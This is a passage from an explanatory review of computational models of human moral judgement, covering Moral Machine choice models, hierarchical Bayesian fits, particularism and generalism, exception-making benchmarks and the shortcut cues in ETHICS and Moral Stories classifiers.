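When a dilemma has thousands of answers and no sign of a fault, the recorded share is more reliable than the network's prediction. In one dilemma between old and young pedestrians, 52.3% of 5,758 people chose to kill the group on the left. The choice model predicted 63.5% and the network 40.3%. With so many answers, the standard error is only 0.7 percentage points, so unless this entry is faulty too, both models were wrong by more than 11 points. Subtracting the network's prediction from the choice model's gives a residual of 23 points, about twice the choice model's real error.

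Comparing the models revealed a gap in the choice model. In one dilemma from the 2019 paper, a car can either stay on course and hit a pregnant woman crossing illegally or swerve and hit a cat crossing legally. 77.9% of people saved the woman. The network predicted 79.7%, but the choice model predicted only 41.1%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally exceeded the difference between the weights it assigned to the woman and the cat.

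Under the softmax rule, 41.1% means that the value of the woman's side was 0.36 lower than that of the cat's, while 77.9% would require it to be 1.26 higher, so the choice model's value difference was too low by about 1.6. Giving pregnant women a higher weight would correct this prediction but would also change the predictions for every dilemma between a pregnant woman and other people. Agrawal and colleagues instead added a feature that applies only when the choice is between humans and animals.

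That feature and a similar one for age were two of the six comparisons that the Moral Machine's designers had used to generate dilemmas, so the researchers added all six. They continued for three more rounds for the 2020 paper, dividing the comparisons more finely (for example, separating old versus adult from adult versus young) and then combining them with the signal and the direction of the car. The final choice model has 211 weights, by a count of the published list, so it is simple only in that a person can read what each feature refers to.

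Agrawal and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that visitors noticed the six comparisons without being told about them. That is plausible, since people may well focus on whatever distinguishes two groups. But the features also describe how the website built its dilemmas, which affects what the weights mean. In the final model, a dog's own weight (0.333) is almost the same as a man's (0.339), because separate features now account for most of the preference for humans. A choice between saving two men and saving a man and a dog doesn't seem to fit any of the six comparisons, so the model would predict an almost even split, which seems very unlikely to match what people would choose.

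Most of the later uses of the method that these sources describe are not about moral choice. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) cites a 2023 study of the game four-in-a-row, which used networks trained on 82.8 million moves to find systematic failures in a model of how people choose moves. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) sets out to automate the method.

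### Testing the analyst's findings on new people

Researchers can overfit too, because someone who looks through hundreds of residuals will find patterns, some of which will be accidents of the dataset. Agrawal and colleagues therefore picked three of their findings and tested them in preregistered experiments, recording their predictions and methods before collecting the data. They recruited 2,086 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person judged 28 dilemmas, 14 of which tested the predictions.

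The first experiment tested whether people are less likely to save criminals than to save other humans when saving them means killing a dog. Participants saved criminals 9–24 percentage points less often than they saved homeless men, old men or other men, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant.

The second concerned children who cross illegally. Moral Machine visitors had been more lenient towards a child alone than towards a child with an adult, as if they held only the adult responsible. The researchers predicted four significant differences and eight non-significant ones, and ten of the twelve were correct. However, in the preprint's table of results, the effect runs in the opposite direction from the original data. When a boy was crossing illegally in the car's path, for example, 71% of participants saved his side if an adult was with him and 64% if not. Among Moral Machine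 visitors, the figures were 52% and 64%. The researchers describe the result as a confirmation, so the column labels may be the wrong way round. Even then, the effect is only about half as large as in the original data.

The third experiment tested scenarios with no crossing signal. In the Moral Machine data, people treated a woman in the car's path as if she were halfway between crossing legally and crossing illegally, but they treated a man almost as if he were crossing illegally. The same was true of athletes and large people. All eight predictions were correct. With no signal, for instance, participants saved a man in the car's path 14% of the time, well below the 25% midpoint between the legal and illegal cases.

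Of the 38 predictions, 36 held, so noise had mostly not misled the analysts. But they tested only three of the many patterns in the final model. The experiments also used pictures made with the Moral Machine's own design tool, so they can't show whether the patterns depend on that format.

The experiments also give less support to the model's numerical predictions. When a criminal was crossing illegally in the car's path and the alternative was to hit a dog, 37% of Moral Machine visitors saved the criminal, compared with 63% of the new participants. Across the six versions of this dilemma, the new participants saved criminals 15–26 percentage points more often. A model can therefore correctly predict that people value criminals less than other humans and still be wrong about which choice most people in a different group will make.

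### Models of individual people

The comparisons so far are between models of the whole population, which can learn from millions of answers. A model of one Moral Machine visitor usually has only 13 or 14 answers to learn from, which is far too few for a network and hardly enough for a choice model.

In work first reported in 2017, Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a separate choice model to each of 1,303,778 people. Each model had 23 weights, fitted to an average of about 14 comparisons per person (18,254,285 in total). In these models, the probability that a person prefers option X to option Z is Φ(β·(X − Z)), where β is the person's list of weights and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve very similar to the softmax rule.

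When a model has more weights than there are recorded answers, it can usually match every answer. No set of weights is then the best fit, because multiplying them all by ten makes the recorded answers even more probable. The size of the weights therefore depends on where the fitting program stops, or on any penalty the researcher adds.

Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 comparisons per voter may be too few for accurate individual models, and their simulations suggest the same. They invented voters with known weights and tested how often the fitted models led to the correct group choice among five options. With ten features, the group choice was correct 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% after 100. With twenty features, the figures fell to 74.6% and 88.2%. They contrast their study with a food-donation project in which many participants answered as many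 as 100 questions and the individual models predicted choices with about 90% accuracy.

They then averaged the 1.3 million sets of weights into a single model, expecting much of the individual error to cancel out. For choices between two options, this model agreed 98.2% of the time with a simulated vote among the individual models. That figure measures how closely the averaged model matches the vote, not how accurately it predicts people, because the comparison involved no human answers beyond those used to fit the models. If the individual models shared an error, the averaged model would reproduce it and still agree with the vote.

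Kim and colleagues offered a remedy in 2018 called partial pooling. Fitting each person separately uses no information from anyone else, and fitting a single model to everyone ignores the differences between people. Partial pooling estimates each person's weights from both their own answers and the group's. Kim and colleagues assume that the weights of person i come from a normal distribution around the group average:

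wᵢ ~ Normal(w_group, Σ)

The matrix Σ describes how much people differ on each weight and which weights tend to go together. If people who care a lot about babies usually care a lot about pregnant women too, a person's answer about babies also helps the model estimate how much they care about pregnant women. The model estimates the group average, Σ and every person's weights together, which makes it a hierarchical Bayesian model.

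For a single weight, the calculation is a weighted average:

estimate = group average + k × (own estimate − group average), where k = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here τ is the spread of the weight across people, and s is the standard error of the estimate from the person's own answers. Suppose the average weight on saving the young is 0.8 with a spread of 0.5, and one visitor's eight answers suggest 2.0 with a standard error of 1.5. Then k is 0.1, and the pooled estimate is 0.92. If 200 answers from the same visitor also gave 2.0, the standard error would be about 0.3, k would be 0.74, and the pooled estimate would be 1.68, further from the average because there is more evidence that this visitor differs from it.

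To test their partially pooled model, Kim and colleagues took samples of between 4 and 128 visitors, trained on each visitor's first eight answers and predicted the other five. Separate models for each person didn't improve as the sample grew, since one person's answers had no effect on anyone else's model. The two fully pooled models did improve. The partially pooled model also improved steadily, and by the largest sample it predicted better than the other three. Even that sample had only 1,024 training answers, about a hundredth of what the network needed to predict better than a choice model of the population.

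The advantage also appeared in a German experiment in which 201 people completed a series of virtual-reality driving dilemmas. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, refitted the model to these data, and it predicted held-out choices with 82% accuracy and outperformed a model without the group structure. But the results depended on the prior, the model's starting assumption about likely weights. Priors that allowed people to differ more widely improved accuracy. Accuracy reached 85.5% when Sivill added each person's answers to general ethical questions, although this version's accuracy varied a lot between splits of the data.

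A neural network can predict moral choices better than a hierarchical model that assumes the wrong distribution of people's weights. Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, simulated populations of Moral Machine participants, so they knew everyone's true weights. When the weights had a skewed distribution, a network trained on 2,000 simulated people predicted choices better than the hierarchical model, which assumed a normal distribution. The network had learned nothing about individuals, and further training on a person's own eight answers made no significant difference. The hierarchical model still always predicted better than separate models for each person. However, Wiedeman and colleagues gave the hierarchical model the correct group averages and correlations, which researchers studying real people would have to estimate.

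More recent work on the Moral Machine data often avoids fitting a model to each person. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) fits one model per country on the grounds that 13 comparisons per person give low accuracy. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) does the same for 137 countries, with 24 weights each. It excludes countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios, which should prevent most overfitting of the weights. It also excludes countries whose model is right less than 50% of the time, but this check is weak because it uses the same answers the model was trained on, and random guessing would pass it about half the time. A country model gives everyone in the country the same weights, so it can't predict who will disagree with the majority.

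## Is there a compact moral rule to be learned from examples?

A short rule can predict moral judgements in new cases only if the same considerations matter in the same way across cases. This is roughly true of the Moral Machine data, where a simple choice model did almost as well as a neural network, but those dilemmas all combine the same few characters and signals. Philosophers disagree about whether morality has a simple structure, and the answer affects how much a learner can carry over from one case to the next.

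### Principles and particular cases

Moral generalists hold that moral judgement depends on principles, and particularists deny this. Jackson's *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (2016) defines particularism as the view that there are few or no true moral principles and that competent judgement does not need them. Its best-known defender, Jonathan Dancy, argues that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* traces the idea to Aristotle, who thought that moral generalisations hold only for the most part.

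The philosopher Marcello Guarini distinguishes total standards from contributory ones. If "killing is wrong" is a total standard, it has no exceptions, so killing in self-defence is wrong. If it is a contributory standard, the fact that the act is a killing counts against it, but the fact that it was done in self-defence counts in its favour and may outweigh the first.

A generalist can also write the exception into the rule, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* notes, so that killing is wrong except in self-defence. But adding an exception for every awkward case is a form of overfitting, and the rule gives no guidance on the next one. Redefining the words doesn't help either. If "murder" means wrongful killing, then "murder is always wrong" is trivially true, as *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* (2023) points out, and a learner would still have to work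 out which killings are wrongful.

The table shows what each view would require of a model when cases differ on ten yes-or-no features.

| View | Effect of a feature | What the model must learn |
|---|---|---|
| Strong contributory standards | Same direction and size in every case | 10 weights |
| Weak contributory standards | Same direction, but the size varies | 10 directions, and whatever changes the sizes |
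| Particularism | Even the direction may change | At worst, a verdict for each of 1,024 combinations |

Dancy thinks that moral questions have right answers. His thesis is about moral reasons themselves, whereas a model can predict people's judgements as long as those judgements are regular. Even if Dancy is right about morality, people might still judge by crude rules, and a model of those rules would predict their judgements well.

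### Guarini's networks

In 1999 Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without any moral rules. Guarini has tested this idea since 2006 with small networks that classify short cases of killing and letting die. In each case in the version Guarini described in 2013, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, with motives and consequences drawn from a list of fourteen. The network receives the case one phrase at a time and outputs 1 for permissible or −1 for impermissible. It has about 800 weights, by a count of its connections. Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on 267.

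Some of the cases are based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which you wake up connected to a violinist who will die if you disconnect yourself. Guarini trained the network to permit letting someone die to escape an imposed burden like this, but not to permit killing for the same purpose. He used four training cases and 33 test cases of each kind, and the network classified all 66 test cases in line with its training. So although it had far more weights than examples, it did not merely memorise the eight training cases.

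Guarini then examined how killing and freedom from a burden affected the output. When a meaningless input replaced the verb, so that Jill did something unspecified to Jack and gained her freedom, the network classified the case as "permissible". It classified a killing with no motive or consequence as "impermissible". Guarini infers that killing counts against an act, that freedom from a burden counts for it, and that killing outweighs freedom when both are present.

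Guarini's analysis of the network's 24 hidden units, the internal values between input and output, suggests that the parts of a case make their own contributions to the verdict. Along the direction in which these values vary most, features such as killing and revenge move a case towards the impermissible side, while self-defence and the relief of extreme suffering move it towards the permissible side. By one statistical measure of distance, killing to escape a burden is even closer to the permissible cases, although the final output is "impermissible". This pattern is hard to explain if the network treats "killing to escape a burden" as an indivisible whole with its own verdict, as a committed holist could claim.

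Guarini concludes that contributory standards describe the network better than strong holism does, so the network doesn't support particularism in the way Dancy hoped. But Guarini allows that other features can change how much a consideration counts. Planning may make a killing worse in a bank robbery, for example, but less bad in a defensive war, where it helps to keep the killing under control. The limit is surveyability, which is also central to Guarini's earlier paper *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*. A standard is surveyable if it is short enough to use in practical reasoning. If the list of conditions that determine whether a consideration counts is too long for that, a true principle may still exist, but nobody could reason with it.

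These results depend on the verdicts Guarini supplied. Each case has a single fixed label, and a network that fits labels with a contributory pattern will probably reproduce that pattern internally. The experiment shows that a flexible model can arrive at contributory standards without anyone programming them in, but it is not evidence that ordinary people's judgements follow such standards.

### How much error to expect

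Even if people's judgements follow principles, the recorded judgements contain errors, and the expected size of those errors affects how detailed a principle a learner should fit. In *Why Health Is Not Special*, the economist Robin Hanson (2002) compares moral reasoning to fitting a curve to data points, where the points are intuitions about particular cases and the curve is a set of principles. A complicated curve can pass close to every point, while a simple one leaves larger gaps, which the person fitting it has to attribute to error.

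In the Bayesian version, each curve's score is its prior probability, which is usually higher for simpler curves, multiplied by the probability of the data if that curve were correct. If the errors have a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the complicated curve reduces the total squared gap by D, the data are e^(D/2σ²) times as probable under that curve as under the simpler one.

Suppose D is 8 and the prior favours the simple curve by 20 to 1. If σ is 1, the data favour the complicated curve by 55 to 1, so it is nearly 3 times as probable as the simple one overall. If σ is 2, the data favour the complicated curve by only 2.7 to 1, so the simple curve is about 7 times as probable. Given the same points, someone who expects larger errors should therefore choose the simpler principle.

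Hanson discusses the common feeling that health care is morally special, and argues that it evolved because our ancestors showed loyalty by caring for sick allies. He treats the feeling's accidental origin and its hidden bias towards one's own group as signs of error. He proposes fitting principles mainly to intuitions about other areas of life, then applying those principles to health. He says this "might, but need not" lead to a principle as simple as utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on total welfare.

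Hanson's errors, however, are departures from moral truth. A bias that everyone shares helps predict what people will say, because it will affect the next person's answer too. If people treat health care as special, a predictive model should reflect that, whatever the source of the feeling. Only errors that vary from one answer to the next, such as lapses on close calls, are a reason to fit a simpler rule. That reason weakens as answers accumulate, because a real improvement in fit makes D grow with the number of answers while the prior stays the same.

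A simple rule can also miss a real distinction. In Guarini's data, a rule based only on whether the act frees someone from a burden would misclassify half of the 74 burden cases, because it ignores the difference between killing and letting die. The same problem can arise when a model predicts people's answers. Suppose 80% of people accept letting someone die for some purpose and 30% accept killing for the same purpose. If the two kinds of case were equally common, a model that ignored the distinction would predict 55% for both, and more data would not correct the error.

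Hanson cites Dancy as a theorist who thinks we should not doubt our intuitions about cases. In the curve-fitting picture, that means setting the noise, σ, close to zero, so that almost any added complexity is worthwhile. If the aim is prediction, data can settle much of this disagreement. Asking people the same questions again shows how noisy their answers are, and testing on held-out answers shows whether a distinction improves predictions.

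### Learning a rule from a few examples

People often learn the scope of a rule from very few examples. Children told not to break promises usually conclude that the rule covers their own promises and does not require them to stop others from breaking theirs. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues explain this in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* with the size principle from Bayesian learning theory. When two hypotheses fit the examples and one covers only some of the cases the other covers, the narrower one is more probable.

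*Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates the principle with dice. A friend picks a die at random and rolls it 12 times, and every roll is below six. A ten-sided die could do that, but it would be a coincidence. Any particular sequence of such rolls has probability (1/6)¹² with a six-sided die and (1/10)¹² with a ten-sided one, so the rolls favour the six-sided die by (10/6)¹², or about 459 to 1. If the friend owns three dice, with six, eight and ten sides, the probability that the chosen die is six-sided is 43% after the first roll and 97% after the twelfth.

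The same calculation works for rules. The narrow rule "don't break toys" forbids a subset of what the wide rule "don't break toys or let others break them" forbids. Suppose half of all violations of the wide rule involve letting others break toys, and adults correct violations at random. Five corrections in a row for breaking a toy would then have a probability of 1/32 under the wide rule and 1 under the narrow rule, so they would favour the narrow rule by 32 to 1. A single correction for letting someone else break a toy would rule out the narrow rule.

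This inference depends on how adults choose their examples. If 95% of the violations that adults notice under the wide rule are acts of breaking, the same five corrections favour the narrow rule by only 1.3 to 1. A child who assumed random sampling would be too confident in the narrow rule. Similarly, a model can fit effects of a survey's design that are then misread as moral preferences.

On its own, the size principle would also favour memorisation, because the smallest hypothesis that fits any set of examples is that only those exact acts are wrong. Learners avoid this conclusion only if they start with assumptions about what moral rules are like, either by considering a limited set of plausible rules or by giving very specific ones a low prior probability.

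*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) suggests where some of those assumptions come from. In the earlier experiments by Nichols and colleagues, participants needed just one example of someone intentionally causing an outcome to infer that a new rule prohibited only causing it. In the toy example, one correction would favour the narrow rule by just 2 to 1. Ayars and Nichols propose that people have learned a more general fact, an "overhypothesis", that most rules are about what one does. If nine in ten familiar rules are like that, a single example raises the probability of the narrow rule from 90% to 95%. The experiments don't rule out an innate bias, which could produce the same behaviour.

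Partington, Nichols and Kushnir extend the statistical account to rules that apply only to one's own group, and argue that people can learn these without a deep-rooted tribal bias. May accepts much of the theory but doubts that it covers all moral learning. For example, many Americans changed their attitudes to gay people after relatives or friends came out. May attributes much of this change to people noticing an inconsistency in their own views, which is different from inferring a rule's scope from examples.

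### Exceptions that nobody has listed

May also observes that parents rarely spell out the exceptions to the rules they teach. Yet people readily judge exceptions they have never met. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) presents MoralExceptQA, a collection of 148 vignettes about breaking three rules, with judgements from people in the United States. One of the rules, a ban on "cannonballing" into a summer camp's pool, was invented for the study. The table gives some examples.

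| Rule | Reason for breaking it | Share who allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| No cutting in line | A flight leaves in three hours | 5% |
| No cutting in line | A diabetic customer urgently needs sugar | 88% |
| No interfering with property | A stranger offers $100 to have a neighbour's windows broken | 3% |
| No interfering with property | A stranger will shoot a man's son unless he paints over a mural by his neighbour's daughter | 87% |
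| No cannonballing, because splashes ruin the children's art | The child is small and makes no loud noise, but makes a big splash | 32% |
| No cannonballing, because noise distracts the art class | A bee is attacking the child | 70% |

Always following the literal rule would match the majority in 61% of the vignettes. The exceptions in the other 39% aren't arbitrary. The experimenters varied whether breaking the rule would defeat its purpose, who would benefit and who would be harmed. A model could use these few features instead of a list of exceptions.

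The pool cases also suggest a generalist reply to Dancy. Being quiet is presumably a good excuse for breaking a rule meant to prevent noise, but it is irrelevant to a rule meant to prevent splashes. The relevance of quietness changes from case to case, as particularists say it can, but a single consideration, the rule's purpose, explains the change. But working out a rule's purpose, and whether an act defeats it, takes a great deal of background knowledge, so a compact principle may leave most of the complexity in the description of the case. And because the experimenters chose which features to vary, the vignettes can't show how often people make exceptions for other reasons.

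The language models of 2022, since superseded, handled these exceptions badly. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, was 64% accurate, and over 98% of its errors came from sticking to the rule when most people would break it. Jin and colleagues then had it answer questions about the rule's purpose and the gains and losses before giving a verdict. Accuracy rose only to 66%, but the F1 score, which penalises a model for always giving the more common answer, rose from 54 to 64.

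This improvement is weak evidence that the model had learned the structure behind people's exceptions. On the question about the rule's purpose, the model had an F1 score of 37, below the 42 for random guessing. The extra questions also made its probabilities worse at predicting how people would divide, raising the cross-entropy from 1.59 to 3.20.

### Separating values from mistakes

A compact model that predicted everything people did might still not reveal what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person's behaviour as the result of two hidden parts. A reward function, R, gives the value the person places on each act in each situation. A planner, p, turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the policy π = p(R), which specifies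 what the person does in every situation.

Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, a preference for the simplest explanation, which Armstrong and Mindermann measure by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. They show that this preference doesn't exclude absurd explanations such as these:

- The person values nothing, and the planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.
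- The person values exactly what they do, and the planner always chooses the most valued act.
- The person values the opposite of what they do, and the planner always chooses the least valued act.

The proof relies on the absurd pairs being easy to construct. A program that describes any correct pair can also compute the policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into one of the absurd pairs. In any reasonable programming language, the absurd pairs are therefore almost as short as the shortest correct pair. Reversing both the values and the planner of a sensible pair also gives a correct pair of about the same length. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones, because it must specify human biases in detail.

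Ordinary choice models have a small version of the problem. Suppose the probability of saving the younger of two patients is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the person values saving that patient and β is how reliably they act on their values. If they save the younger patient 80% of the time, the data determine only the product βd, which is about 1.39. The values β = 1 and d = 1.39 fit, but so do β = −1 and d = −1.39, which describe someone who prefers to save the older patient and usually does the opposite. Researchers exclude the second description by assuming that people mostly choose what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative and argue that it can't be derived from observations alone.

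This limit matters much less for prediction. The theorem concerns a learner who already knows what the person will do in every situation, and all the competing explanations predict the same behaviour. They differ about what the person would do if they made no mistakes. In the example, one explanation implies that the person would always save the younger patient, and the other implies that they would always save the older. A researcher who wants to predict people's choices after longer reflection can give them more time and record what they choose, without first deciding which choices were mistakes.

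### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

A stronger claim is that no feasible method could learn to predict human behaviour from examples. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues set out to prove this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagine an engineer who can draw unlimited, error-free examples of situations paired with human behaviours, and who must find a program of limited length that imitates those behaviours. To succeed, the engineer need only have a non-negligible probability of finding a program that produces human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance.

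The proof uses a problem that computer scientists already knew to be intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve it grows unmanageably as the inputs get longer. In this problem, either a small program predicts the data perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than chance, and the task is to find out which. A fast method for learning human behaviour would solve it, because one could apply the method to the data and test whether the resulting program beat chance on new samples. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore conclude that learning human-like behaviour must be intractable too.

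*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof is flawed because it requires a method that works on any data an efficient process could generate. Human behaviour is a particular kind of data with a great deal of structure. Records of people's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. Researchers have already trained programs to recognise the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, yet the same proof would show that this is impossible. It would even show that no program can be trained to sort bright images from dark ones.

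Guerzhoy adds that learning methods have built-in biases towards certain patterns, and that a suitable bias can make a structured problem manageable even if arbitrary problems are not. The objection is sound, and the theorem doesn't establish its main claim. But Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and repeats the narrower criticism in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026).

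Existing models of moral choice, such as the Moral Machine network, already predict much better than chance. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about how difficulty grows as situations become more complex. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that very simple situations may be manageable. The theorem's arbitrary data most resemble an extreme particularism in which any combination of features could have any verdict. Nobody could learn to predict such judgements from a feasible number of examples, but the regular patterns in people's answers about pedestrians, queues and swimming pools show that their judgements are more orderly than that.

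## Do models trained on written moral judgements learn concepts or wording?

Models trained on written moral judgements learn some of both. They respond correctly to many changes in what a text describes, but part of their accuracy comes from the way people phrase right and wrong acts. When researchers choose test cases in which the usual phrasing is missing or misleading, accuracy falls, sometimes to chance.

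### Shortcuts in labelled text

A text classifier takes a passage and gives a probability for each of several labels, such as "wrong" and "not wrong". It represents each word as a list of numbers and passes these lists through layers of adjustable weights, which combine them so that "shot" can mean something different in "shot a deer" and "shot a film". Researchers usually start with a language model and fine-tune it, meaning that they train it further on statements that people have labelled. Fine-tuning lowers the cross-entropy:

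−Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ)

Here sₙ is the nth statement and jₙ is someone's judgement of it. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) write out this loss in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. They point out that even a model that generalises well could at best reproduce a poll of the people who supplied the judgements, taken when they supplied them.

The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the recorded label, so the model can lower it by using any feature of the text that predicts the label. A shortcut is a surface cue that predicts the label but has no moral bearing on the answer. Many shortcuts come from annotators' habits, since someone who has to invent dozens of wrong acts may keep using the same few verbs.

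Suppose that 40% of the statements in a dataset contain a word that predicts the correct label 90% of the time. A classifier that relies on these words and guesses on the other statements will be right on 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 66% of statements. It will also score 66% in a held-out test, because the same annotators wrote the test statements with the same habits. Its reliance on wording will show only when it is tested on text from people who write differently.

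A model that relies on wording may miss a change in meaning and give the same prediction for two texts that people judge differently. It may also give different predictions for two texts that people judge alike, because the phrasing has changed. Minimal pairs, which differ in a word or two and in moral meaning, test for the first failure, and paraphrases test for the second. Both tests are necessary because a model that always answered "wrong" would pass every paraphrase test. People also react to phrasing, so the tests should compare the change in the model's prediction with the change in people's judgements.

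### ETHICS and its hard test set

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. In the commonsense part, a model judges whether a narrator clearly should not have done what they describe. Crowdworkers wrote about 10,000 short scenarios in pairs, one describing a clearly wrong act and the other an act that is not clearly wrong. Another 11,000 longer scenarios are posts from the internet forum that Lourie and colleagues used, each with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. Five workers relabelled each short scenario, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed. Few close calls remain, so disagreement between people should explain only a small part of a model's errors.

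Hendrycks and colleagues took two precautions against shortcuts. They had workers write similar texts with different labels. In one pair, Eric sees a man running towards a lift and either holds the door with his foot or presses the button to close it. They also built a second test set, the Hard Test, by adversarial filtering, which removes examples that a model classifies easily.

For the filtering, they trained two small language models on 80% of the candidate examples and recorded each model's loss on the other 20%. They did this five times with different splits, so that every example had a loss from both models. The examples with the highest average loss became the Hard Test, and the ordinary test set is a sample of the rest. The table gives the percentage correct on the ordinary test and then on the Hard Test.

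| Model | Commonsense | Justice | Average of all five parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 / 50.0 | 6.3 / 6.3 | 24.2 / 24.2 |
| Average of word meanings, ignoring order | 62.9 / 44.0 | 10.3 / 6.6 | 33.5 / 22.2 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 86.5 / 48.7 | 26.0 / 7.6 | 51.6 / 24.0 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 90.4 / 63.4 | 56.7 / 38.0 | 68.0 / 44.1 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge, fine-tuned | 85.1 / 59.0 | 59.9 / 38.2 | 71.0 / 47.9 |
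| GPT-3, with a few examples in its prompt | 73.3 / 66.0 | 15.2 / 11.9 | 39.3 / 32.3 |

The justice scores are low partly because a model gets credit only if it labels every claim in a group of related claims correctly. With four claims in a group, ALBERT's scores of 59.9% and 38.2% would correspond to labelling about 88% and 79% of individual claims correctly if its errors were independent.

The model that ignores word order provides the clearest evidence of shortcuts. It can't represent who did what to whom, yet it classifies 62.9% of the ordinary commonsense cases correctly. It does worse than guessing on the hard cases, presumably because the filter removed many cases whose wording suggests the right label and kept those whose wording suggests the wrong one.

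For the other models, the size of the drop doesn't measure how much they rely on shortcuts, because the filter selects mistakes of every kind. About 18% of the commonsense examples ended up in the Hard Test. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 14% of all examples, for whatever reason, and the filter models make the same mistakes. In every 100 examples, its 14 errors will be among the 18 hardest, so it will get only 4 of those 18 right and score 22% on the Hard Test. This is especially likely to affect BERT, since one of the filter models is a compressed version of it. GPT-3 lost only seven points on commonsense. It may have learned fewer of the annotators' habits, because it was given a few examples instead of the whole training set, but its mistakes may also differ more from those of the filter models.

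The Hard Test's filter removed examples that were easy for two small models from 2019, but a larger model may pick up cues that they missed. *Ethic-BERT* (2025) therefore overstates what the test does by presenting it as a way of ensuring that models use "deeper moral reasoning rather than statistical shortcuts".

Changes to single sentences are easier to interpret. The table shows some that Hendrycks and colleagues reported. The first three rows concern a narrator who tells a woman to get sterilised "to improve the gene pool", and the percentages are BERT-base's estimates of the probability that the narrator is clearly in the wrong. The other rows give RoBERTa-large's scores for how pleasant a situation is.

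| Change to the sentence | Output before and after | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "Lauren" becomes "Ruth" | 55% → 46% | Only the name |
| "Her" becomes "Lauren" | 37% → 55% | A name replaces a pronoun |
| "Advised her" becomes "commanded her" | 37% → 63% | The narrator becomes coercive |
| A cup is half empty instead of half full | 0.2 → −1.7 | Only the phrasing |
| The narrator wins $101,000 instead of $100,000 | 15.2 → 14.9 | The prize is larger |
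| The narrator sees many starving people instead of one starving child | −10.9 → −7.8 | More people suffer |

In each of the first two rows, a change in phrasing moves the model's prediction across 50%. In the third, commanding someone is worse than advising them, so a higher probability is reasonable, although Hendrycks and colleagues also treat this as oversensitivity to framing. The 37% for advising seems wrong. The last two outputs move in the wrong direction after a change of meaning. The cup is harder to classify, because people may also find a half-full cup more pleasant.

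### Moral Stories

In *Moral Stories*, Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) looked for shortcuts by controlling which stories went into the test set. Each of their 12,000 stories has seven sentences: a norm, a situation, the main character's intention, a moral action and its consequence, and an immoral action and its consequence. In one story, the norm is to keep pets on a leash, and James wants to tire out his border collie. In the moral version, he walks her on the leash for an hour, and she flops on the floor exhausted. In the immoral version, he lets her run free, and she jumps on a pedestrian, who threatens to call animal control.

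The researchers told the writers to avoid morally charged words such as "steal" when describing the actions. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large to classify single actions as moral or immoral, using three different splits of the data:

- Norm distance: They grouped the norms into 1,000 clusters by meaning and tested on stories from the most isolated clusters.
- Lexical bias: They listed 100 words that occur mostly in moral actions or mostly in immoral ones, and tested on stories whose actions contain none of them. The training stories contained 2.6 on average.
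- Minimal pairs: They tested on the stories whose two actions have the most similar wording.

| Information given to the model | Norm distance | Lexical bias | Minimal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 84% | 79% | 80% |
| Action and norm | 92% | 88% | 87% |
| Action, norm, situation and intention | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| All of these and the consequence | 99% | 99% | 99% |

When the model has only the action to judge, its accuracy is five points lower on test examples without the telltale words than on those with unfamiliar norms. When it also has the norm, situation and intention, the difference is one point. The model therefore seems to depend on these words mainly when it lacks the information for a better judgement. For instance, letting a dog run free isn't obviously immoral unless one knows the norm.

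The 79% score is still well above chance, but it isn't clear why. The model may have learned what people disapprove of, or it may use cues subtler than the 100 listed words.

The 99% in the last row comes from a shortcut. The writers tended to give moral actions good consequences and immoral actions bad ones, so the model can classify an action by whether its consequence sounds good. Accuracy stays at 98–99% when the consequence is the only extra information. Emelin and colleagues consider this pattern mostly true to life, but a model that learned it would probably misjudge a kind act that turned out badly.

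The splits are also easier than their names suggest. In the minimal-pairs test set, the average edit distance between the two actions is 0.46, which appears to mean that nearly half the text differs, far more than a word or two. The test norms are more isolated than the training norms, but they are still everyday norms from one earlier collection, Social Chemistry. Without results for a random split, nobody can tell how far accuracy fell below an ordinary held-out score.

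### Delphi

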